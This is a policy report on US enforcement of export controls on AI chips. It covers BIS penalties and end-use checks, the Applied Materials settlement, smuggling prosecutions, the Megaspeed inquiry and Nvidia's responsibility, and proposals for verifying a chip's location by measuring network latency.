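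The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the three ratings a check can receive. A check is favourable if the buyer is using the goods as the rules require, and unfavourable if the officer finds a sign of misuse or diversion. It is unverified if the officer can't complete it, perhaps because the buyer won't cooperate or nobody can find the goods. After a bad result, staff should put the buyer on an internal watch list or refer the case to BIS's agents.

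The agents can subpoena emails and payment records, question employees, and hold shipments at a port. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS detained 705 shipments and seized 232, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It sent 455 warning letters, which carry no fine, and completed 53 administrative cases. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, though many of these concerned guns, drones or aircraft parts rather than chips.

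If the agents find signs of wilful conduct, they refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. BIS can pursue its own administrative case at the same time. It sends the company a proposed charging letter, and most companies then settle. Those that don't can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, but the under secretary in charge of BIS makes the final decision. BIS only has to show that a violation probably occurred, while prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

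The maximum civil penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. The company then cannot take part in any export of goods subject to the EAR, and nobody may export such goods to it or service those it has. This would probably be worse than any fine for a firm that builds servers around American chips and sells them abroad.

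A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS, which is called voluntary disclosure. It has to do so before the government learns of the violation from somebody else. Under BIS's guidelines, a disclosure roughly halves the starting figure for the fine. On the Pasig order, the highest starting figures would be:

| Seriousness | If the seller disclosed it | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
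| Ordinary | $12.8 million | $25.6 million |
| Egregious | $25.6 million | $51.2 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as cooperation, the involvement of senior managers and the quality of the company's checks. Deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation counts against the company. A disclosure to BIS doesn't rule out prosecution, and the Justice Department has a separate disclosure policy for criminal cases.

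### The Applied Materials settlement

Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million for selling ion implanters to the Chinese foundry SMIC. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The penalty is the second largest that BIS has imposed, according to Manufacturing Dive, after the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023.

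The facts come from BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, in which the company admits the conduct. On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to sell SMIC these machines. The company had already been planning to move part of the work to South Korea in case of such a restriction. The day after the letter, a manager told employees, "we need to go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December.

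Applied Materials began building the machines in Massachusetts, then sent the half-finished modules and nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea. Workers there finished and tested the machines and shipped them to SMIC. The company's trade staff reasoned that this work "substantially transformed" the machines into Korean products, which could be outside US control. When a shipment met a checklist they had drawn up, they manually overrode the block in the company's export software. But substantial transformation is a test from customs law and is not in the EAR, and BIS concluded that the machines had remained American.

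Applied Materials shipped 54 systems this way between March 2021 and June 2022, and tried to ship two more. BIS valued all 56 at $126,250,150 and set the penalty at twice that, the legal maximum. The company must also carry out two audits of its exports to China. BIS imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it, and the denial will lapse if the company pays and completes the audits on time. According to BIS (2026), the executives and compliance staff responsible no longer work there. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

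Applied Materials (2026) blamed its "misunderstanding" of the rules, and BIS used the same word in its order but still imposed the maximum penalty. That penalty is easier to understand given that the company had applied for more than 1,100 export licences and could have asked BIS whether its reading of the rules was right. It was also waiting for licences to sell the same machines to the same customer while it shipped them through South Korea.

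The penalty probably exceeded the direct profit from the sales. Applied Materials' gross margin was about 47% in those years, so the 54 delivered systems would have earned it roughly $56 million before overheads, less than a quarter of the penalty. But the company was also protecting its other business with SMIC. It estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, and its managers feared that SMIC would turn to foreign suppliers. If the implanters preserved half of that business for one year, the gross profit would have been around $235 million, nearly as much as the penalty. The penalty was only about 1% of the company's revenue in its 2022 financial year, and it came more than three years after the last shipment.

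### Staff, budgets and checks in China

BIS has few people for this work. In its 2026 budget request, BIS (2025) said its enforcement officers each handle an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than officers at comparable agencies. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the administration asked for considerably less than that.

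| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |
| BIS's whole budget | $235 million | $450 million |

Appropriators from both parties seem willing to fund most of this. The House committee's bill provides the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*, and the Senate committee's bill provides $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. However, BIS can't hire based on a committee bill alone, and new agents need training before they can run cases. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce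 plan.

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Few checks take place in China. The inspector general counted 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over the five years to September 2024, or about one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports there. That ratio overstates the problem, because most of those exports were presumably harmless and BIS picks the riskier ones to check. The poor follow-up is harder to excuse, since BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its records, some for years. It had never carried out 23 of them, and its managers learned this only from the auditors.

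China also limits what the officers can do. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges their visits to Chinese companies and sends its own officials along. The ministry can delay or refuse a visit, and a dishonest buyer gets time to prepare. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would restrict a buyer if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, and would start moving the buyer to the Entity List after another 60 days. Checks in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. The threat probably helped, as did the end of China's pandemic restrictions.

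Checks in China do little to catch smuggled AI chips, because the paperwork lists a buyer in another country. BIS's officers in South-East Asia are more likely to find that the chips are missing from the data hall where they should be.

### When does breaking the rules pay?

A seller that cares only about money will break the rules if its profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale, so a seller facing that maximum breaks even when the chance of detection is half its profit margin.

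If the server maker earns 10% on the Pasig order, its profit is $2.56 million and the maximum penalty is $51.2 million. The profit exceeds the expected penalty if the chance of being caught and fined in full is below 5%. The expected penalty is about $1 million at a 2% chance and about $5 million, twice the profit, at a 10% chance. Applied Materials had a much higher margin on its machines, so its break-even chance would have been more than 20%.

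Nobody outside BIS knows how likely a violation is to be detected, and BIS may not know either, because it can't count the violations it misses. The chance of being penalized matters more to a seller, and it is lower than the chance of being detected. In fiscal 2025 BIS sent more than eight warning letters for each administrative case it completed. Companies often pay less than the maximum fine, and a fine paid four years later costs the seller less than the same fine paid today.

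This sum leaves out much of what a large listed company fears, including a denial order, prosecution of its managers and trouble getting future licences. A front company with no assets can close before anybody collects the fine, so only the risk of prison, or of losing the chips, is likely to deter the people behind it.

Officials say that deterrence has already improved. Kessler told the committee that too many businesses used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business", and that BIS's total penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a single case, Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. Without it, civil penalties would have been $13 million, only a little more than the $10 million of 2024. Applied Materials' payment likewise accounts for most of the increase in 2026. The record so far shows a few very large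 cases, which other large companies will certainly have noticed, rather than a much higher chance of being caught.

The administration also wants higher fines. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) compares the $374,000 figure with the roughly $1.2 million that the government can charge for each unlawful arms export. Raising the figure to that level would not increase the maximum fine for sales above $600,000, because twice the value of such a sale is already more than $1.2 million. It would matter for somebody who ships one or two servers at a time. To deter large sellers, Congress would have to raise the multiple of the sale's value or BIS would have to catch more of them.

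### More agents, paid tips and duties on server makers

The simplest way to catch more violators is to hire more investigators. The 2027 request includes 290 new positions for enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress in April to approve the money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in testimony that fines would cover the cost of the agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

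Past figures partly support Lutnick. Peters reported that the enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But a few companies paid most of that, and more agents won't necessarily bring in another case as large as Cadence's. An agency that has promised to cover its own costs would also be tempted to pursue large firms for paperwork errors instead of smugglers who can't pay.

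Businesses complain that they will get more policing and less help. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* objects that almost none of the new money would go to licensing support. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise describes BIS as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. However, BIS answered 35,516 enquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before, though some of that increase may reflect how confusing the rules had become. The complaint deserves some weight, because a company that can't get a clear answer is more likely to invent its own theory of what the rules allow, as Applied Materials did.

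Congress could also pay whistleblowers. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting fine. In a case the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid out more than $2 billion under a similar programme for securities fraud. The approach suits export violations because many employees could see what was going on in both the Cadence and Applied Materials cases. It could also deter violations, because each colleague who knows about a sale would have a strong financial incentive to report it.

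Companies worry that employees will report problems straight to the government instead of internally, where somebody could stop a shipment before it leaves. Congress could address this by letting employees report internally first without losing their priority for a reward. A harder problem is that agents with 26 cases each would have to sort the good tips from the bad, so rewards would work much better with more staff.

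Other proposals concern what happens after the first sale. Exporters must already keep records for five years, but a server maker that sells to a distributor often doesn't know who owns the machine a year later. Congress or BIS could require each reseller to record the serial numbers and report the new owner. An agent investigating Pasig could then trace the 64 servers in an afternoon instead of sending subpoenas to several countries. Dishonest resellers would have to lie in writing, which is easier to prosecute than silence. The records would still depend on the resellers' honesty, and companies would be giving the US government a fairly complete list of their customers.

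BIS could also make its 2025 recommendations mandatory for server makers, which deal with data centres more directly than Nvidia does. They would have to confirm a data centre's owner, users and power supply before shipping, and report orders they refused, much as banks report suspicious payments. At present, a buyer that one seller turns away can try another, and BIS may never hear of the refusal.

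Such checks add proportionally more to the price of small orders. If an independent site inspection costs $50,000, it adds about 0.2% to the Pasig order but 12.5% to the price of a single $400,000 server. Requiring checks on every order would therefore mostly burden small buyers such as universities and hospitals, which are rarely the problem, and could send some of them to foreign suppliers. Applying the requirement only to large orders, and counting repeat purchases by the same buyer together, would spare most of them. Smugglers would then split their orders among several front companies, as they probably do already, but they would have to fake another set of owners, addresses and power contracts for each extra company.

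## Smuggling cases, Megaspeed and the senators' warnings to Nvidia

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that AI chips were reaching China illegally. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. He had long denied this and was publicly acknowledging it for the first time, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators had been writing to him and to the Commerce Department about the problem for 17 months.

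### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the transfer of a lawfully sold item to an unauthorised buyer, place or use. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 100 AI servers for its own data centre. Sending ten of them to Shenzhen without a licence would be diversion. So would selling ten to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence, even if the servers never left their racks.

If the company had instead rented the ten servers to a developer in Shenzhen in 2025, it normally wouldn't have broken any US rule. Since November 2026, whether such a rental breaks the rules has depended on how much computing power the company rents out. A licensed sale of H200s to Tencent isn't diversion either, but Tencent would be diverting the chips if it resold them in breach of the licence.

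Chips that can be sold without a licence can also be diverted. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips in that country without a licence (*News and Updates*, 2026). Anyone who then sent those chips to China would still need one.

Politicians often fail to distinguish these cases. In his opening statement, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, listed smuggling, intermediaries and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. All three give Chinese companies computing power, but a Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips is not in itself evidence of a crime. The developer may have rented the chips, bought them before the controls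 began, or bought them under licence.

### Three prosecutions

Prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments published on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). The departments value the chips at billions of dollars. One case probably accounts for most of that value.

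| Case | Goods | Value | Alleged route | Steps in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | AI servers | About $2.5 billion in sales, at least $510 million of it traced to China | Taiwan and South-East Asia | Three men charged, March 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million | From the United States to China, partly through other countries | One man and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two other men charged |
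| Florida | 400 A100s shipped; 50 H200s and ten H100 computers stopped | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |

The Super Micro defendants are a co-founder of the server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for buyers in China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Assuming a server with eight chips costs $400,000, that is about 1,275 servers, or 10,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion would be about 50,000 chips, but it covers everything the company bought, and prosecutors may not be able to show that all of it reached China.

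Prosecutors allege that the men used false paperwork and misled Super Micro's compliance staff about where the servers were. They did not charge the company.

The Texas company Hao Global and its owner admitted their part in a smuggling scheme investigated under Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips using documents that misdescribed the goods and hid the buyers. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the company's funding to China. They also charged the head of a Chinese-owned technology firm in Virginia and the owner of a New York company. Agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

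The Justice Department announced the Gatekeeper case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The government was therefore prosecuting people for smuggling a chip whose sale to China it had just decided to allow. The two decisions are legally consistent, because the defendants had no licence and their sales went through no independent laboratory or customer screening. But a defence lawyer can fairly ask a judge how dangerous the H200 is if Tencent is allowed to buy it, and that could affect the sentences.

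The Florida case is small. Prosecutors say the defendants used a company registered as a property business to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia, and that agents stopped two later shipments. If Chinese buyers were still willing to pay smugglers at the end of 2024 for a chip from 2020, legal supply must have been very short.

US prosecutors mostly catch the people in these networks who operate in the United States. They can arrest a seller in Texas and seize servers in a Virginia warehouse, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China, so the final buyers rarely face trial. To pursue intermediaries, US prosecutors depend on countries such as Singapore. Breaking a US export rule isn't a crime there, so Singapore's prosecutors need a local offence such as fraud. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use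 servers worth about $390 million.

### How many chips have reached China illegally?

The criminal cases give only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. If every charge in the table is true, the cases account for 15,000 to 55,000 chips, depending on how much of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China.

In June 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the best-known estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. They put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked from press reports of particular deals and had to judge how many others went unreported.

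Press reports miss most smuggling deals, but they can also overstate the number of chips smuggled. Reporters may count the same servers twice when one dealer resells them to another, and some dealers advertise chips they don't have.

In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade that at least $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government stopped sales of the H20. At $50,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that would be about 20,000 chips. The evidence for this figure is firmer, but it covers only three months, and the halt in H20 sales had probably pushed black-market demand above its usual level.

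A later estimate from the research group Epoch AI is much higher. Its central estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a range of roughly 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is harder to compare with the earlier estimate because one B200 counts as more than two H100s. Even so, it implies that smuggling grew a great deal after 2024 or that the earlier central estimate was too low.

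Trade figures are easy to misread. Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025, and some commentators took this as a sign of mass smuggling. Nvidia replied that it records sales by billing address, and that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. Many international companies handle their purchasing there. A large gap between billing and shipping is a reason to ask where the goods went, but it doesn't show how many were smuggled.

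Smuggling was significant on any of the middle estimates, and smugglers may well have delivered more chips in 2024 than the roughly 96,000 that Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026. The lowest estimate for 2024, 10,000 chips, would be minor by comparison. No published evidence rules it out, although the Super Micro charges make a figure that low look unlikely for 2025.

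### The senators' letters and Nvidia's answers

In July 2025, as Huang prepared to visit China, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican who sits with her on the Banking Committee, asked him not to meet companies suspected of undermining the chip controls. They also asked him to avoid anyone working with the Chinese military or intelligence services. They worried that a visit might make such companies look respectable, or that the talks might reveal gaps in the controls.

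Nvidia argued, as it usually does, that the United States gains when the world's AI software runs best on American technology. This didn't address the request, which was about whom Huang met. Huang went to Beijing a few days later, and during the trip Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it of licences for the H20.

Banks and Warren wrote again on 23 March 2026, this time to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a few days after the Super Micro charges. They asked him to investigate whether Huang had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's licences, and they wanted licences suspended. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) gives the two remarks from 2025 that they cited. In one, Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and added that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be putting it in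 a backpack. In the other, he said that Nvidia's customers knew diversion was not allowed and "monitor themselves very carefully".

The point about weight was weak even when he made it. A two-ton rack is hard to carry through an airport, but it's ordinary cargo for a freight company. The servers in the Super Micro case are smaller than a Grace Blackwell rack and travel on pallets. Nvidia made a better argument in 2025, when it called a data centre built from smuggled parts a losing proposition because the company provides service and support only for authorised products. The lack of support must be a drawback for buyers, but evidently not enough of one to stop them buying.

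Huang then declined to appear at a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*). Warren replied that "the American people deserve answers in a public forum" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify*, 2026).

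Warren and Senator Chris Coons sent the third letter, dated 11 November 2026, to the government instead of Nvidia. They asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, including licensing decisions, diversion investigations, notes of Huang's calls with the President, and any inventory checks at data centres in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They wanted written confirmation by 17 November.

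One Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, was the main reason the senators went in 16 months from asking Nvidia to be careful to asking whether the government had failed to act on what it knew.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Its former parent is 7Road Holdings, a Chinese games business. Warren and Coons, citing the New York Times, write that Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be roughly 96,000 chips, nearly twice as many as in the whole Super Micro case.

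Megaspeed's purchases totalled $4.8 billion, and nobody has shown publicly how much of what it bought, if any, went to China. A company that rents chips to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia could have spent the same amount lawfully before November 2026. The case therefore depends on whether Megaspeed's chips are still in the data centres.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to the joint statement. Huang testified that he learned of it that year. In February 2025, Singapore began a separate inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). In May, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

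In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Neither government has published the findings. Huang left Megaspeed on 30 August.

Nvidia also made its own checks. In October 2025, after the press reported the investigation, it said it had found no reason to believe that Megaspeed had diverted its products. It had stopped selling to the company four months earlier. In December 2026 Huang told the senators that, at some point after he heard of the investigation in 2024, Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. If this was before October 2025, Nvidia's public statement left out something important.

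A refusal like that can make an inventory check almost worthless. If 5% of Megaspeed's servers were missing, an inspector who picked 60 at random from the purchase records and asked to see each one would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gone. But if the company chose which halls the inspector entered, the inspector might find nothing missing, however many servers were gone. Megaspeed may have had an innocent reason for refusing, such as a customer's contract that kept visitors out, and it denies wrongdoing.

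### The halted inquiry

The Commerce Department stopped working on the case in the second half of 2025. The fullest account is a New York Times report based mainly on unnamed officials and summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet Teter and sent the emails to Kessler, who told them to continue and follow procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause.

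Warren and Coons mention another reported contact, from Bloomberg: a call from Teter to Kessler about Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive.

The joint statement of 17 November covers the same months but doesn't mention Teter or a pause. It says the Justice Department "took the lead role" in a criminal investigation after the June check. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on why the case moved. The pause alone is poor evidence of interference, because prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand back so that two sets of agents don't question the same witnesses. A lawyer whose client has received a request for records also has good reason to speak to the people who sent it.

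Teter's use of Kessler's name is harder to dismiss as routine. Kessler ran both the agency investigating Nvidia's customer and the agency deciding on Nvidia's licences, and in August 2025 Nvidia was negotiating with the administration over the H20. Even if he did nothing wrong, agents who learn that their chief has been talking to a company with a stake in the case may hesitate to press it. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring companies to contact investigators only through the investigators' own lawyers, with a written record.

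No charges in the Megaspeed case were public on 1 December 2026, nearly 18 months after the check in Singapore, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Criminal cases across several countries take years, but BIS can put a company on the Entity List without a conviction and on much weaker evidence. Listing Megaspeed in mid-2025 would have warned every server maker and distributor, whereas a "no sell" list at Nvidia bound mainly Nvidia. Warren and Coons complain that officials who knew of the concerns "did not move to block the continued flow" of chips to Megaspeed and related companies.

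### Huang's resignation and the inquiries in Congress

In the autumn of 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang, who isn't related to her, acknowledged a close personal relationship with her. This affects enforcement only if it helped Megaspeed get chips or warned it of what investigators were doing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) reports that public records don't establish that she was an intelligence asset, or that anyone illegally diverted chips. China has called the claims smears, and Singapore has stressed that its investigation of her isn't about espionage.

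Nvidia's board opened an investigation, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (Scripps News, 2026) reported on 12 November that Huang had resigned. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November. Nvidia announced that senior officials had given the board their views and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating. The board has also formed a committee on national security and export controls, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer.

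President Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had found no sign that Huang had broken the law, and he urged Nvidia to continue its internal inquiry into its export compliance (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). Presidents rarely clear an executive while prosecutors are still investigating one of his company's customers. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in criminal smuggling cases rather than as their focus (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

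House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. At the Senate hearing two days later, Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors. Huang stood by his earlier remarks, saying, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

His own timeline makes that hard to accept in full. He says he had known since 2024 that the government suspected a large customer of diversion, yet in 2025 he told reporters there was no evidence of any. He can argue that this was literally true, because an investigation isn't proof, but a listener would have taken it to mean that nobody had serious grounds for suspicion. Whether he broke any law probably depends on what Nvidia told officials directly, since the export rules punish false statements to BIS and he made these remarks to the press.

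*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee expects Lutnick to appear on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't. Some senators also want to subpoena Nvidia's directors, and Scott has demanded that the company preserve its documents.

### How far should Nvidia answer for its customers' customers?

Huang argued at the hearing that diversion happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers and they have sold servers to data centres. Asked about companies that rent computing power to users with possible links to China's military, he said "obviously they're not my customers". On the same day, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

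American courts are often sympathetic to this defence. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had helped traffickers by supplying dealers who sold to them. The court held that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to stop them. The case was decided under a statute about guns, but a chipmaker could make much the same argument.

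BIS's recent penalties were for companies' own exports, so they don't settle whether a company is liable when someone else resells its products. Cadence and Applied Materials both supplied listed Chinese buyers. So did Bosch, the German engineering group, which agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million for sending Huawei $72 million of sensors and car software without a licence.

Nvidia has more control over resale than a typical manufacturer. Its best chips have been scarce for years, so it has a large say in who gets them, and buyers need its software and support long after delivery. In November 2026 it used this control to limit how much of data centres' business could come from Chinese companies. Nvidia therefore can't plausibly claim that it has no influence over its customers' customers, though it can more fairly claim that it often doesn't know who they are.

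Congress could make Nvidia pay for every chip found in China without permission, even if Nvidia didn't know it was going there. If 140,000 chips a year were smuggled in and the charge was $30,000 for each, the bill would be $4.2 billion, or about 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its late-2026 rate. Nvidia could afford that, and it would have a strong reason to find cheap ways of tracking chips. But its cheapest response might be to stop selling to small companies in poorer countries. An honest cloud firm in Jakarta would then lose its supply because Nvidia couldn't be sure of it, while a smuggler with an American front company might look safe. Nvidia would also be paying for crimes by people who had deceived it, at least until it could recover the money from them.

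One compromise is to hold the manufacturer responsible once it has a specific warning. U.S. drug wholesalers work under a similar rule. They must report suspiciously large opioid orders and investigate them before shipping, although they never meet the patients. For Nvidia, a warning might be a BIS request for records or a customer's refusal to let inspectors see all its chips. Nvidia would then have to stop supplying that customer, tell its server makers to do the same, and report the matter to BIS.

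By that standard, Nvidia's record with Megaspeed is mixed. It stopped selling to the company within about a month of the request for records in May 2025, which was reasonably quick. But Huang already knew of the investigation in 2024, so sales may have continued for at least five months after he heard of it. Nvidia could have a defensible reason, because investigators sometimes prefer a supplier to keep selling so that the suspect isn't alerted. Nvidia might also argue that an investigation is only a suspicion, and that dropping every customer under investigation would punish some innocent ones.

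Huang testified to the Senate that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This does not cover everything the law counts as knowledge, because a seller also has knowledge if it was aware of a high probability of diversion or deliberately avoided finding out.

Who is to blame for Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed could depend on what Commerce told Nvidia and when. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent the company about Megaspeed. If they contain a clear warning from 2024, Nvidia will have trouble explaining the sales that followed. If Commerce only asked general questions until May 2025, the government bears much of the blame for those sales, because it had suspicions and the power to act on them.

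## Checking where a chip is after it is sold

US officials can check where an exported chip is by reviewing the seller's paperwork or visiting the buyer's data centre. They cannot use either method to track hundreds of thousands of chips for years after the sale. Researchers have therefore proposed that chips provide proof of their rough location, and in December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that could require this.

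### What paperwork and visits miss

An export leaves invoices, shipping documents and an export declaration, which show where a server was meant to go. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that server makers often sell through distributors, who sell to many small resellers around the world. BIS's records are a tally of past shipments, so they don't show what is in a building today. A smuggler can also forge the export documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as the least effective way to verify a chip's location.

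They rate visits much more highly, but BIS has too few officers to visit more than a small share of buyers. An inspector sees only what is there that day, and a buyer can stage it. According to the Super Micro indictment, the defendants put the maker's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers standing in for machines that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection.

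Avellar and Grunewald suggest some cheaper checks. An auditor could direct a live video tour and ask staff to open a randomly chosen rack, though AI-generated video has made this less reliable. BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy. That would be hard to fake, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise counterfeits.

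An automatic check could query every connected chip every day. It would be less thorough than a visit but would help BIS decide which sites to visit.

### From a signal to a distance

The leading proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the method. It has four steps:

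1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip's key produced the reply, and notes the time taken.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

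Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has at most *t*/2 milliseconds to reach the chip, so

greatest distance in km = 200 × *t*/2 = 100 × *t*

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is nearly always shorter, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay.

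IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo responds in 9.33 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 km of the landmark, which rules out China. A chip in Shanghai responds in about 48.5 milliseconds, so it could be anywhere within 4,848 km, either inside or outside China.

A slow reply is very weak evidence of where a chip is. In IAPS's data, messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as those between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. The check is therefore most useful for letting honest owners confirm that their chips are where they say they are.

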